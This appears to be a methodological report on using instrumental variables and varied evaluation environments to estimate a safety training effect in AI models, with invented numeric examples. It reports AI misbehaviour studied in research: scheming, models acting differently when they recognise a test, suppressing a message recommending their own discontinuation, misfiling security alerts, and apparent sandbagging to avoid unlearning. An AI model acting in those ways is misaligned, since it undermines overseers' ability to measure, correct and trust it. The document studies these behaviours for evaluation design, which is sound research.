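# Using varied evaluation environments as instruments to estimate the effect of a safety intervention on an AI model

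## What an instrument is and how it estimates an effect

Instrumental variables are a statistical method for estimating how strongly one thing causes another when researchers cannot set the cause directly. Economists began developing the method in the 1920s to separate supply from demand in market data, and medical statisticians later adapted it to trials in which some patients do not take their assigned treatment. A developer who changes an AI model to make it safer faces a similar problem. Testing the model before and after the change shows whether it misbehaves less often, but not why. The model may have adopted the rule that the training taught, or it may behave better for some other reason, and how it is likely to behave outside the tests depends on which explanation is correct.

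Developers run such before-and-after tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a test, carried out with OpenAI, of a training method meant to reduce scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The training significantly reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. However, no published study appears to have applied the full instrumental-variables method to a language model. The statistics are long established, but their application to safety training is a proposal, and the numbers in this report's worked examples about AI models are invented.

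### A model before and after safety training

Suppose a developer trains a model to check each consequential step against the permissions its user has given. This training is the intervention, T. The developer saves a version of the model, called a checkpoint, before the training (T = 0) and another after it (T = 1), then tests both in the same environments. An environment is one evaluation setting, with its scenario, prompts, tools and cues. A run is one sampled episode of a checkpoint acting in an environment.

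For each run, the developer records M, which is 1 if the model applied the rule and 0 otherwise, and Y, which is 1 if the model took an unsanctioned action, such as deleting files without permission, and 0 otherwise. The average of M over many runs is the model's rule use. Rule use is a mediator, a variable through which the intervention changes behaviour. A model that applies the rule can still take an unsanctioned action, because it can check the permissions and misread them.

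### Confounding

Comparing runs in which the model applied the rule with runs in which it did not can mislead us about the rule's effect, as the invented counts below show. Half the runs take place in easy scenarios, where a permitted route to the goal is obvious, and half in hard ones, where the permitted route is slow or blocked. Each row covers 100 runs.

| Checkpoint | Scenarios | Runs applying the rule | Unsanctioned actions among them | Runs not applying the rule | Unsanctioned actions among them |
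|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Easy | 50 | 0 | 50 | 15 |
| Before training | Hard | 10 | 4 | 90 | 63 |
| After training | Easy | 90 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| After training | Hard | 70 | 28 | 30 | 21 |

The checkpoint from before training applied the rule in 60 runs and took an unsanctioned action in 4 of them, or 7%. It did not apply the rule in 140 runs and took an unsanctioned action in 78 of them, or 56%. The true effect of applying the rule is to lower the rate by 30 percentage points, from 30% to zero in easy scenarios and from 70% to 40% in hard ones. The difference across all runs is 49 points because it also includes 19 points due to difficulty. The model is less likely to apply the rule in hard scenarios, so most of the runs without the rule are hard. It is also more likely to misbehave in hard scenarios, whether or not it applies the rule.

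Statisticians call this confounding, where another variable affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, so a plain comparison mixes its influence with the effect of the cause. In this table, the developer can remove the problem by comparing easy runs with easy runs and hard runs with hard runs. In real evaluations, though, some of the difficulty arises inside the run, when a tool returns an error that closes the permitted route or the model misunderstands a file it opened early on, and the data has no column for it. The resulting problem is unmeasured confounding, which the tutorial *Instrumental variable methods for causal inference* (*Statistics in Medicine*, 2014) describes as unmeasured differences between treated and untreated groups that exist before treatment and also affect the outcome.

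Economists met this problem early because the people they study choose their own treatments, and those who choose a treatment already differ from those who decline it. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) contrasts this with the agricultural experiments from which modern statistics grew, where researchers decided which fertiliser each plot received. A model in a test is closer to the people than to the plots. The developer decides which checkpoint acts in a run, but whether the model then applies the rule depends on what it encounters there.

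### The three conditions

An instrument is a variable that changes the cause under study and affects the outcome only through that cause. In the simplest version of the example, the intervention itself is the instrument and rule use is the cause under study. Three conditions have to hold.

- **Relevance:** the instrument shifts the cause. Training must change how often the model applies the rule. The size of that change is the first stage.
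- **Independence:** nothing else that affects the outcome influences how the instrument is assigned. The trained checkpoint must not, for instance, get the easier scenarios.
- **Exclusion:** the instrument affects the outcome only through the cause. Training must change unsanctioned actions only by changing rule use.

A diagram helps distinguish the three conditions. It has three boxes in a row, labelled "training", "rule use" and "unsanctioned actions", with an arrow from each box to the next. A fourth box, for unrecorded difficulty, has one arrow to rule use and another to unsanctioned actions, and these two arrows represent the confounding. Relevance means that the arrow from training to rule use exists. Independence means that there is no link between difficulty and training. Exclusion means that no arrow runs directly from training to unsanctioned actions.

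The developer can measure relevance. It can largely ensure independence by giving both checkpoints the same scenarios, tools and scoring, and by randomising anything that must differ between them. Independence fails if, for example, the developer rewrites the environments between the two rounds of testing.

Exclusion is harder to justify, and Imbens calls it the most critical and typically the most controversial of the assumptions. Imbens and Angrist (1994) point out in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* that randomisation does not guarantee it. In a vaccination experiment that Imbens reviews, researchers sent letters to randomly chosen physicians, reminding them of the coming flu season and encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. The letter is an instrument for vaccination. But a physician who receives it might also advise patients to avoid exposure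 to the flu, and then the letter affects their health other than through the vaccine, even though it was mailed at random. Similarly, safety training may teach the rule and also make the model generally more hesitant, so that it takes fewer actions of any sort.

### The ratio estimator

With the conditions in place, the estimate takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the probability of an unsanctioned action that a run would have if the model did not apply the rule. It is high in hard runs and low in easy ones, and the developer need not know it. Let β be the effect of applying the rule, for the moment the same in every run. The probability of an unsanctioned action in a run is then

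p + βM.

Average this over the runs of each checkpoint and subtract the earlier checkpoint from the later one:

change in the rate of Y = change in the average of p + β × change in rule use.

Independence means that the two checkpoints face equally difficult runs. Exclusion means that training does not alter p by some other route. Together they make the change in the average of p zero. Relevance means that the change in rule use is not zero, so one can divide by it:

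β = change in the rate of Y ÷ change in rule use.

In the table, training raises rule use from 60 of 200 runs to 160 of 200 (0.3 to 0.8), so the first stage is 0.5. Runs with unsanctioned actions fall from 82 of 200 to 52 of 200 (0.41 to 0.26), a change of −0.15. Dividing this change by the first stage gives −0.15 ÷ 0.5 = −0.30, so going from a model that never applies the rule to one that always does would lower the rate of unsanctioned actions by 30 percentage points. This equals the effect within each kind of scenario, although the calculation doesn't use the difficulty column.

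The same division is common throughout applied economics. IZA World of Labor's *Using instrumental variables to establish causality* uses the example of a 1947 British reform that raised the school leaving age from 14 to 15. The reform lengthened men's schooling by 0.397 years on average and raised their wages by about 1.2%, so a year of schooling raised wages by 0.012 ÷ 0.397, or about 3%. Plain comparisons of more and less educated people give 6–10%. According to the article, the likely reason is that abler pupils both stay at school longer and earn more, so ability plays the same role here as the hard scenario.

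In the vaccination experiment, with 2,861 patients, the letter raised the share vaccinated by 0.119 and lowered the share who went to hospital with flu by 0.015. The ratio of these changes gives an estimated vaccine effect of −0.125, with a standard error of 0.090, so the result is consistent with no effect. The standard error is large partly because the first stage, the letter's effect on vaccination, is small. Dividing by 0.119 multiplies the noise in the hospital figures by more than eight. A developer whose training barely changes rule use would have the same problem, however many environments the test suite contained.

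### Several instruments: two-stage least squares

The table contains two instruments, the switch to the trained checkpoint in easy scenarios and the same switch in hard ones. In easy scenarios, rule use rises by 0.4 and unsanctioned actions fall by 0.12. In hard scenarios, rule use rises by 0.6 and unsanctioned actions fall by 0.18. Dividing the change in unsanctioned actions by the change in rule use gives −0.30 in both cases, because the invented counts contain no noise. If chance had made the falls 0.10 and 0.19 instead, the ratios would be −0.25 and −0.32, and the developer would need a way to combine them.

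Two-stage least squares is the standard estimator. The first stage regresses M on the instruments, which gives each run a predicted rule use. For easy scenarios the prediction is 0.5 before training and 0.9 after it; for hard scenarios it is 0.1 and 0.7. The second stage regresses Y on these predictions, with separate baselines for easy and hard scenarios. The predictions vary only with the instruments, so every easy run of the trained checkpoint gets 0.9, whatever happened in that run. The tool error that made the model less likely to use the rule and more likely to misbehave therefore no longer distorts the comparison.

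With the noisy figures the estimate is −0.296. It lies nearer to the hard scenarios' ratio because training moved rule use more there. When every row has the same number of runs, each ratio gets a weight in proportion to the square of its first stage, here 0.16 against 0.36. With a single instrument that takes two values, the method reduces to the ratio estimator. For readers who want the matrix form, Long, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Hidden Confounding using Instrumental Variables and Environments*, give it as follows, with the letters changed to match the example and the baselines included in both Z and M:

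M̂ = Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀM, and β̂ = (M̂ᵀM̂)⁻¹M̂ᵀY.

They derive the estimator from moment conditions, which are equations in which some average is zero at the true value of the effect. Writing the estimator this way also allows other weightings.

### Whose effect the ratio estimates

The example so far assumes that applying the rule lowers the risk by the same amount in every run, which is rarely plausible. A permissions check may lower the risk a lot when the permissions are clear and very little when they are ambiguous. If the effect varies this way, we have to ask which runs the −0.30 applies to.

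Imbens and Angrist answered this in 1994. Their paper and *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993; journal version 1996) supply the vocabulary that most later authors use. Here a run is a scenario plus the random draws used in sampling, and we imagine both checkpoints playing it. Always-takers are runs in which the model applies the rule both before and after training. Never-takers are runs in which it applies the rule neither before nor after. Compliers are runs in which it applies the rule only after training, and defiers are runs in which it does so only before.

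If there are no defiers, the table gives the share of runs in each group. The model applied the rule in 30% of runs before training, so 30% are always-takers. It still failed to apply the rule in 20% after training, so 20% are never-takers, and the remaining 50% are compliers. Training doesn't change rule use in always-takers or never-takers, so by the exclusion condition it doesn't change their outcomes either. The whole fall of 0.15 therefore comes from the compliers, and the average effect among them must be −0.15 ÷ 0.5 = −0.3. Imbens and Angrist named this the local average treatment effect. In the vaccination experiment, it describes only the estimated 12% of patients who got the vaccine because of the letter.

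The ratio leaves out the 40 runs in which the trained model did not apply the rule, and 30 of those were hard. If the developer extended the rule to those runs through more training, −0.30 might be a poor forecast of the benefit.

Different instruments also have different compliers. IZA World of Labor cites a study in which two instruments for schooling gave returns of 4.8% and 14.0% a year, because one affected people with a lot of schooling and the other affected people with little. Two environments can likewise give different ratios even when all three conditions hold. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, showed that under suitable conditions two-stage least squares then estimates a weighted average of the effects on the different compliers. They also covered causes that vary by degree, such as years of schooling. The number of steps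 a model checks would be a similar cause.

Some critics question why anyone would want to estimate the local effect. Imbens quotes the economist Angus Deaton, who wrote, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE". Imbens replies that researchers should report what the data can establish for compliers and admit that it may not hold for everyone else. The objection seems weaker than usual for a developer, because compliers are the runs in which this training changed the model's use of the rule, and the effect in those runs is much of what the developer set out to learn. The objection still applies when the developer wants to know what the rule would do if the model always applied it.

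The assumption that there are no defiers deserves more suspicion. Imbens and Angrist call it monotonicity, meaning that the instrument may push runs towards the rule or leave them unchanged, but must not push any away from it. Suppose that 60% of runs are compliers, with an effect of −0.30, and 10% are defiers, with an effect of −0.60. The first stage is still 0.5. The change in outcomes is 0.6 × (−0.30) − 0.1 × (−0.60) = −0.12, so the ratio is −0.24, which understates the rule's benefit in both groups. With more defiers, the ratio can reach zero or change sign even though the rule helps in every run. De Chaisemartin (2017), an econometrician, warns that the resulting figure could be very misleading. Imbens is less concerned when defiers are few relative to compliers.

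It is hard to predict whether safety training will produce defiers. Imbens defends the assumption that there are none when the instrument works as an incentive. For example, a letter that encourages vaccination gives no one a reason to refuse the vaccine. Training that rewards the use of a rule seems similar. But Imbens and Angrist describe two officials who screen applicants for a social programme, one of whom admits more people than the other. The lenient official probably still rejects some applicants whom the strict one would have admitted, because each weighs several criteria. Training replaces one set of model weights with another, and in that respect the two checkpoints resemble the two officials.

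Repeated runs allow a partial check that isn't possible with patients seen only once. If rule use falls after training in any single scenario, by more than chance would explain, that scenario contains defiers. A rise in every scenario is reassuring but does not prove that there are none. Researchers still have to argue for either monotonicity or homogeneity, which in its simplest form means that the effect is the same for everyone. According to the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, a valid estimate needs one of these two assumptions in addition to the three conditions.

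### Recognition

The exclusion condition is particularly hard to satisfy in tests of AI models, because the model may respond to the fact of being tested. Recognition means that the model treats a situation as a test, whether or not it says so; the literature calls this evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recognising an evaluation, verbalising that recognition and acting on it. A developer who searches the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests catches only verbalised recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines the unverbalised kind as an internal state that does not cause the model to generate any acknowledgement of the evaluation. Unverbalised recognition may be common. In six open-weight models,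 *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found at most a weak prompt-by-prompt correlation between an internal signal of being under evaluation and what the model stated.

The exclusion condition fails if training changes how often the model recognises a test and that recognition changes its behaviour. Suppose that applying the rule lowers the rate of unsanctioned actions by only 0.20, and that the same training also makes the model more likely to take a scenario for a test, which lowers the rate by a further 0.05 across all runs. The total change is 0.5 × (−0.20) − 0.05 = −0.15. The developer divides this by the first stage, 0.5, and again gets −0.30, which is 1.5 times the true effect. The error is the effect through recognition divided by the first stage, so with a first stage of 0.1 the same 0.05 would add 0.50 to the size of the estimate. Differences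 between environments can fail as instruments in the same way, because a scenario with placeholder names and a conveniently unguarded password may prompt the model to recognise a test as well as to apply the rule. Apollo Research reported that models' growing ability to recognise its environments as tests complicated the results of its before-and-after study. The ratio counts any improvement from recognition as an effect of the rule, but that improvement could disappear in ordinary use, where there may be fewer such cues.

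## Choosing the effect to estimate and designing the environments

A developer who asks what its safety training did may be asking how much behaviour changed in a given environment, how much of that change came through rule use, or how much the model's behaviour depends on whether it classifies the environment as a test. The last two questions generally need an instrument and the first doesn't, so it helps to choose the question before building any environments.

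### Total, mediated and recognition effects

The total effect in environment e is a difference between two averages:

τₑ = average of Y for the trained checkpoint in e − average of Y for the earlier checkpoint in e.

Estimating the total effect needs no instrument, because the developer sets T. In the previous section's invented table, the total effects are −0.12 in easy scenarios and −0.18 in hard ones. With 100 runs per rate, the standard errors are about 0.04 and 0.07, and more runs would shrink them.

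Logs from ordinary use do not allow such a simple comparison. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, a program that decides which of several models answers each query. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the logs than it is. A developer avoids this problem by running both checkpoints on the same tasks.

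The mediated effect is the part of the total effect that comes from the change in rule use. It is the difference between how the earlier checkpoint behaves and how it would behave if it applied the rule in exactly the runs where the trained checkpoint does, with nothing else about it changed. Nobody can observe that hypothetical behavior. If applying the rule has the same effect β in every run, the mediated effect is β times the change in rule use.

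The total effect is not a substitute for the mediated effect. In the previous section's two invented cases, the total effect was −0.15, but the rule accounted for all of the fall in one case and only two thirds of it in the other. A developer couldn't find out how much the rule accounted for by running either checkpoint more times, because that would only make the same two averages more precise. Frauen and colleagues call this a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data, together with stated assumptions, determine the effect uniquely. They separate it from estimation, which is calculating the effect accurately from a finite sample.

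The effect of recognition on behaviour is defined for a single checkpoint. It is the difference in the rate of unsanctioned actions between when the checkpoint takes a scenario for a test and when it takes the same scenario for real work. The effect may differ before and after training, and the developer can study it in a model that has had no safety training.

The effect to estimate depends on the decision. The total effect is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether the new checkpoint behaves better on the test suite. Forecasting behaviour in ordinary use requires knowing how much of the −0.15 would remain without signs of a test.

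### Why an environment is not an instrument for training

Variation in the evaluation environment cannot serve as an instrument for whether a checkpoint has had the safety training. An instrument has to change the cause whose effect we want to estimate, and moving a checkpoint to a different environment does not change whether the developer trained it.

The arithmetic makes the failure plain. In a crossed design, every checkpoint meets every environment, here equally often. The trained checkpoint therefore supplies half of the easy runs and half of the hard ones. Over both checkpoints together, the rate of unsanctioned actions is 0.09 in easy scenarios and 0.58 in hard ones. The ratio estimator would give

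(0.09 − 0.58) ÷ (0.5 − 0.5) = −0.49 ÷ 0.

Relevance is exactly zero. Deliberately breaking the balance makes the estimate worse. Suppose the trained checkpoint supplies 60% of the easy runs and 40% of the hard ones. The rates of unsanctioned actions become 0.078 in the easy runs and 0.598 in the hard ones. Dividing the difference in rates by the difference in shares gives −0.52 ÷ 0.2 = −2.6, which would mean that training lowers the probability of an unsanctioned action by an impossible 260 percentage points. The exclusion condition fails because hard scenarios produce more unsanctioned actions whichever checkpoint is acting.

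Environments are still useful as instruments for other causes. Training raised rule use by 0.4 in easy scenarios and by 0.6 in hard ones, so the interaction between intervention and environment can serve as an instrument for rule use. Cues that make an environment look more or less like a test can serve as instruments for the model's recognition that it is being tested.

### What else differs between two models

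The before-and-after comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two checkpoints are otherwise similar. A developer who saves checkpoints before and after one round of training knows what changed between them, but someone comparing two successive released models does not. The newer model may differ in pretraining data, size and safety methods, and it may be better at spotting tests. In that case, the release cannot serve as an instrument for rule use, because it can affect behaviour through any of these differences.

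Such comparisons can get even the direction of an effect wrong. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) used probabilistic automata, simple machines that generate strings of symbols at random, to study how much training data a language model needs for a given task. One method was to generate many training sets, count how often the task happened to appear in each, and relate the count to the trained model's performance. The other was to set the count exactly without changing how the machine was chosen. The two methods disagreed in all three settings, and in one the trend reversed. Machines that rarely produced the task also tended to differ in structure, so the first method's estimate included the effect of that difference. The models were learning formal languages from scratch, so the result shows that the method can mislead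 but doesn't estimate how wrong a comparison of commercial models would be.

Even two checkpoints from the same developer differ by more than the content of the lesson, because the later one has also had more training of some kind. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists the missing control condition first and recommends a control group that gets everything except the ingredient under study. For a model, this would be a sham-trained checkpoint with the same starting point, amount of training and format of examples, but no rule.

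An experiment by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, suggests that such a control is worth including. They trained small open models on general question-and-answer data with no safety content, and the models became more willing to fulfil unsafe requests. To find out whether the training process or the data was responsible, they had one of the models answer the same questions and then trained it on its own answers. The loss of safety was much smaller, and on one of the two datasets the model was safer than the original after the first pass through the data. Ordinary training can evidently move safety scores in either direction. Comparing the rule-trained checkpoint with a sham-trained one removes the effects that the two kinds of training share, which also rules out some violations of exclusion.

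### One trained checkpoint is one treated unit

Suppose the developer now has 10,000 runs of each checkpoint and estimates a total effect of −0.15 with a tiny standard error. The estimate is precise for these particular checkpoints, but it comes from only one treated unit. Makin and Orban de Xivry define the experimental unit as the smallest observation that researchers can randomly and independently assign to a condition. The developer assigned the training to a checkpoint rather than to individual runs, so all 10,000 runs of that checkpoint belong to the same unit.

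Treating the runs as independent tests of the training method is pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a simulation of a million data packets from a single set-up as "one experimental unit, observed a million times". The mistake is common even in fields with a much longer history of experiments. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, reviewed one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%.

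*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, meaning one trained language model, from the procedure that produced it. Running the procedure again with a different random seed, which changes the order of the training examples, among other things, gives a different artifact. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report, five models trained on the same data with the same settings had harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82. Part of that gap is sampling noise, because the models' answers were sampled at random, but the scores still varied between seeds when Fraser and colleagues removed that randomness. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training. The pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variance in how often the models failed to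 refuse, and the post-training seed accounted for a further 19%.

Variation of this size can hide the effect of an intervention. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters, where accuracy varied more between seeds than it did with any change to data or recipe under study. The paper estimates that about 11 seeds per condition are needed for its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Some outcomes hardly varied, such as the share of reasoning written in the intended language, which was 1.00 for all three seeds. A developer would need to train more than once to learn whether rule use is as stable as that share or as unstable as accuracy.

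A rough formula shows where the effort should go. Let σ be the standard deviation of the training effect between seeds, S the number of trained checkpoints, N the total number of runs on each side of the comparison, and p the typical rate of unsanctioned actions. As an estimate of what the method does on average, the measured effect has variance of about

σ²/S + 2p(1 − p)/N.

With the invented values σ = 0.05, p = 0.3 and N = 10,000, the standard error for one trained checkpoint is 0.050, almost all of it from the first term. A hundred times as many runs would barely reduce it, but splitting the original 10,000 runs across five trained checkpoints would reduce it to 0.023.

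With S = 1, the developer also cannot estimate σ. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) switched several training ingredients on and off. With one seed, it had as many coefficients as observations, which left no data for estimating the noise between runs. Estimating that noise from the spread of the effects themselves gave a standard error of 0.0102 for an effect, in the study's units of loss. Repeated runs later showed a standard deviation of 0.0036 between runs. If errors in different runs are independent, that implies a standard error of about 0.0018 for an effect measured with one seed, so the earlier estimate was more than five times too large. Saving several checkpoints from one training run is no substitute for repeated runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats such checkpoints as repeated measurements of the same run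 and groups its standard errors by run.

One checkpoint can be enough when a developer is deciding whether to release that particular checkpoint, because the runs show well how it behaves, quirks included. It is not enough to support a claim that the method reduces unsanctioned actions, or a plan to apply the method to the next model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on post-training, similarly accepts a single seed for some bounded measurements but not for differences due to training.

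When the developer can train with several seeds, Sellam and colleagues recommend pairing each treated model with an untreated one that starts from the same pretrained checkpoint, and analyzing the difference within each pair. They estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the seeds and the test items, with replacement, and recomputing the average difference.

Repeated training also matters for estimating the mediated effect. A particular seed may make a model more hesitant in general, which lowers Y without affecting the rule. In a single checkpoint, that quirk violates exclusion in every environment. Such quirks average out over many seeds if they go in both directions and are unrelated to the rule, but not if the training makes models more hesitant every time.

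### The closest large study

The large published study closest to this kind of design is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It used 11 environments to study which features of an environment make models take unsanctioned actions. In one, the model decides which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, the model is a spam filter and can misfile a security alert.

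They varied 12 factors within the environments. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals: whether the model has a stated goal, whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want, whether the model is under threat, whether anyone will review its actions, whether the unsanctioned action would work, and whether its reasoning is private. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the amount of irrelevant material and the date of the scenario. They drew each factor's value independently at random for each run. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, and language-model graders classified 21% of the runs as unsanctioned.

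The analysis was a logistic regression, which gives the probability of an unsanctioned action as

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))).

Here b is a baseline, F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the factors in that run, and each c is one factor's estimated contribution. When they pooled models and environments, they gave each combination of model and environment its own baseline.

The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, explicit instructions against misaligned actions, and instructions about how independently to act. Stated goals and goal conflicts also had the most consistent effects. Where they had a clear effect in a given model and environment, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the regression could explain, with most models between 30% and 70%. More capable models did not respond more strongly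 to strategic factors overall, although there was some evidence that they were more sensitive to goal conflicts. Whether the unsanctioned action would succeed made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not weighing consequences very closely, but note that the cues about success were often subtle.

In instrumental-variables terms, this study mostly estimates the reduced form, the effect of an instrument on the outcome. Random assignment satisfies the independence condition for each factor, and the regression estimates how much the factor changes behaviour, but not by what route. For the Claude 4.5 models, the researchers ran the same analysis with stated recognition as the outcome, meaning whether a model remarked that it might be in a test. Several strategic factors, including goal conflict, threats and oversight, changed how often this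 happened. A factor that changes both recognition and the model's reasons for acting is not a valid instrument for either, because it can also affect behaviour through the other. To study safety training with this design, a developer would have to add a pair of checkpoints and record rule use in every run.

The study's choice of scale matters for such an extension. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to differences in rates because they consider a rise from 1% to 5% a bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%. The ratio estimator uses differences in rates, and the two scales can rank environments in opposite orders. In the invented table, training lowers the rate from 15% to 3% in easy scenarios and from 67% to 49% in hard ones. The rate falls more in the hard scenarios, by 18 percentage points compared with 12, but the odds of an unsanctioned action fall by a factor of about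 5.7 in easy scenarios and only 2.1 in hard ones. Either scale is valid, but a developer who wants to count expected incidents should probably use rates, and should say so before seeing which scale makes the training look better.

### Choosing environments by their results

Modern models rarely misbehave in the first draft of an environment. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned actions in their first drafts, so they revised the environments until some appeared. They think this practice is common in misalignment research, and they explain how it can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose a researcher writes a scenario in which the model faces shutdown, sees no misbehaviour, and adjusts the wording until some appears. The researcher then removes the threat, and the misbehaviour drops. It would be a mistake to attribute the drop to self-preservation, because the wording was the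 best of many attempts with the threat present and was never tuned without it, so some drop was likely anyway.

This is circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to study and to measure it. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe how it can produce effects from pure noise. A simulation published by MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, gives an example. The two simulated conditions had no true difference, but using the same data to choose a region of brain activity and to test it produced a difference that looked significant at the 1% level. The difference vanished when separate data were used to choose the region.

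The same thing can happen when a developer selects environments. In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates, the earlier checkpoint takes an unsanctioned action 20% of the time in every environment. The developer runs each environment 20 times and keeps those with at least seven unsanctioned actions, because the others seem too tame to be informative. About nine will pass by chance alone, with an average rate of about 38% in those runs. If the developer uses those runs as the "before" measurement and tests the model again after training, the rate will appear to fall from 38% to 20% even if the training had no effect.

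Independence fails here. The earlier checkpoint's runs entered the comparison because they went badly, while the trained checkpoint's runs entered regardless of how they went. T is therefore correlated with luck, which affects the outcome.

Fresh runs of the earlier checkpoint in the chosen environments would remove this error, but not a subtler one. If the developer spent weeks adjusting the wording against the earlier checkpoint, the wording may depend on oddities of that checkpoint's weights, which any further training might disturb. The earlier checkpoint would then keep misbehaving in fresh runs while the later one would not, even though the rule might have had nothing to do with the difference. A sham-trained checkpoint would reveal this, since it should improve just as much.

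Selecting environments by rule use is no safer. If a developer drops the environments where training barely raised rule use, judging by the same runs it will analyse, some of the remaining environments will have been kept because of chance differences, such as the trained checkpoint making fewer tool errors. Tool errors affect both rule use and the outcome, so this selection lets some of the confounding back in and pulls the ratio towards the plain comparison of runs that used the rule with runs that didn't.

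As a precaution, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on randomly drawn combinations of factors, rather than on the combination most likely to produce misbehaviour, and drew the model at random as well. A before-and-after study could similarly tune its environments on a mixture of models that excludes both checkpoints or includes them equally. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled some conditions more often than others (a goal conflict was present in 75% of runs, for example), so their revisions got more feedback from those conditions and may have suited them better. They also acknowledge that environments tuned to produce misbehaviour may not resemble ordinary use.

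*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) calls for this sort of care. It compares research on AI scheming to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, and argues that studies of scheming often lack hypotheses and control conditions. It does not argue that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

### Number of environments, factors and registration

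Adding environments usually reduces the standard error more than adding runs to each environment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total effect varies between environments with a standard deviation of 0.10, that rates are near 30%, and that the developer can do 600 runs per checkpoint. The standard error of the average effect is 0.049 with six environments of 100 runs each, and 0.033 with 24 environments of 25 runs each. With the original six environments and ten times as many runs, it would still be 0.042.

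This assumes that the environments are different from one another. The 11 environments in the propensity study come from six basic scenarios, so the researchers gave less weight to variations on the same scenario, a fix they call somewhat unprincipled. They would have preferred a statistical model that treats a large sample from one environment as a single data point about a language model's general tendencies, but that would have required many more environments than they could build.

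Evaluators should run both checkpoints in every environment. Krishnamachari calls this blocking and advises running the checkpoints in random order within each block, then analysing the paired differences. For AI models, the order matters when an outside tool, a grader or a hosted model might change during the weeks of testing.

When the features of environments are varied independently, researchers don't need to test every combination. The factors in the propensity study have over seven million possible combinations, but random draws make each factor unrelated to the rest on average. Varying features independently also makes the environments harder to design. Some factors made no sense in some scenarios, and 7 of the 72 pairings of factor and scenario are missing. Järviniemi and colleagues call this constraint the main obstacle to building more environments.

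An example from Gerson and Aditya, who built more than 20 environments in the MATS research programme, shows the problem with changing several features together. They told the model DeepSeek R1 that if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, its developers would not deploy it and would make it unlearn. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. This might look like self-preservation, but R1's reasoning suggested that it was trying to do what the testers wanted. The prompt described them as wanting to find out whether they could deploy the model, and R1 concluded that they wanted a low score. In two rewritten versions, the figure fell to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to R1's ordinary error rate. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the user's wishes explained the behaviour entirely. They may well be right, but both rewrites also made the consequences of a high score less prominent, in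 one case by moving them to a log of past changes. Varying the clarity of the testers' wishes and the prominence of the consequences separately would have shown whether confusion was the whole explanation.

Ambiguous instructions are especially a problem when the aim is to isolate rule use. Safety training might make a model better at guessing what users want, and in an ambiguous environment that alone would reduce unsanctioned actions. This would violate the exclusion restriction, because the reduction would not come from using the rule. Clear instructions reduce this risk because they leave the model less to guess.

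The developer should register a plan containing most of these decisions before the main runs. For an instrumental-variables study, the plan should specify the list of environments, what counts as applying the rule, the main outcome and its scale, and the conditions for discarding a run. The developer can still make changes after registering the plan. Järviniemi and colleagues reported three departures from theirs, including the removal of three models that turned out to be too expensive. The developer can also explore before registering, since Makin and Orban de Xivry point out that researchers can register a plan after a first experiment and before repeating it.

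The plan should also predict how much the training will raise rule use in each environment. If it raised rule use by 0.5 everywhere, the developer could not use the environments to separate an effect through the rule from a constant effect by some other route. The developer therefore needs some environments where permissions matter at every step, some where they matter once, and some where they hardly come up. The rate of unsanctioned actions must also be able to change. In the propensity study, GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in 10 of the 11 environments, so safety training could not have lowered the rate there. Llama 3.3 70B took one in nearly every run of the environment that asked it to review transcripts for cheating, so a change in rule use might have left the rate close to 100%. The developer can use a small pilot to find environments where the rate is too close to 0% or 100%, provided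 that it sets the cut-offs in advance and discards the pilot runs afterwards.

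## Using the interaction of intervention and environment as the instrument

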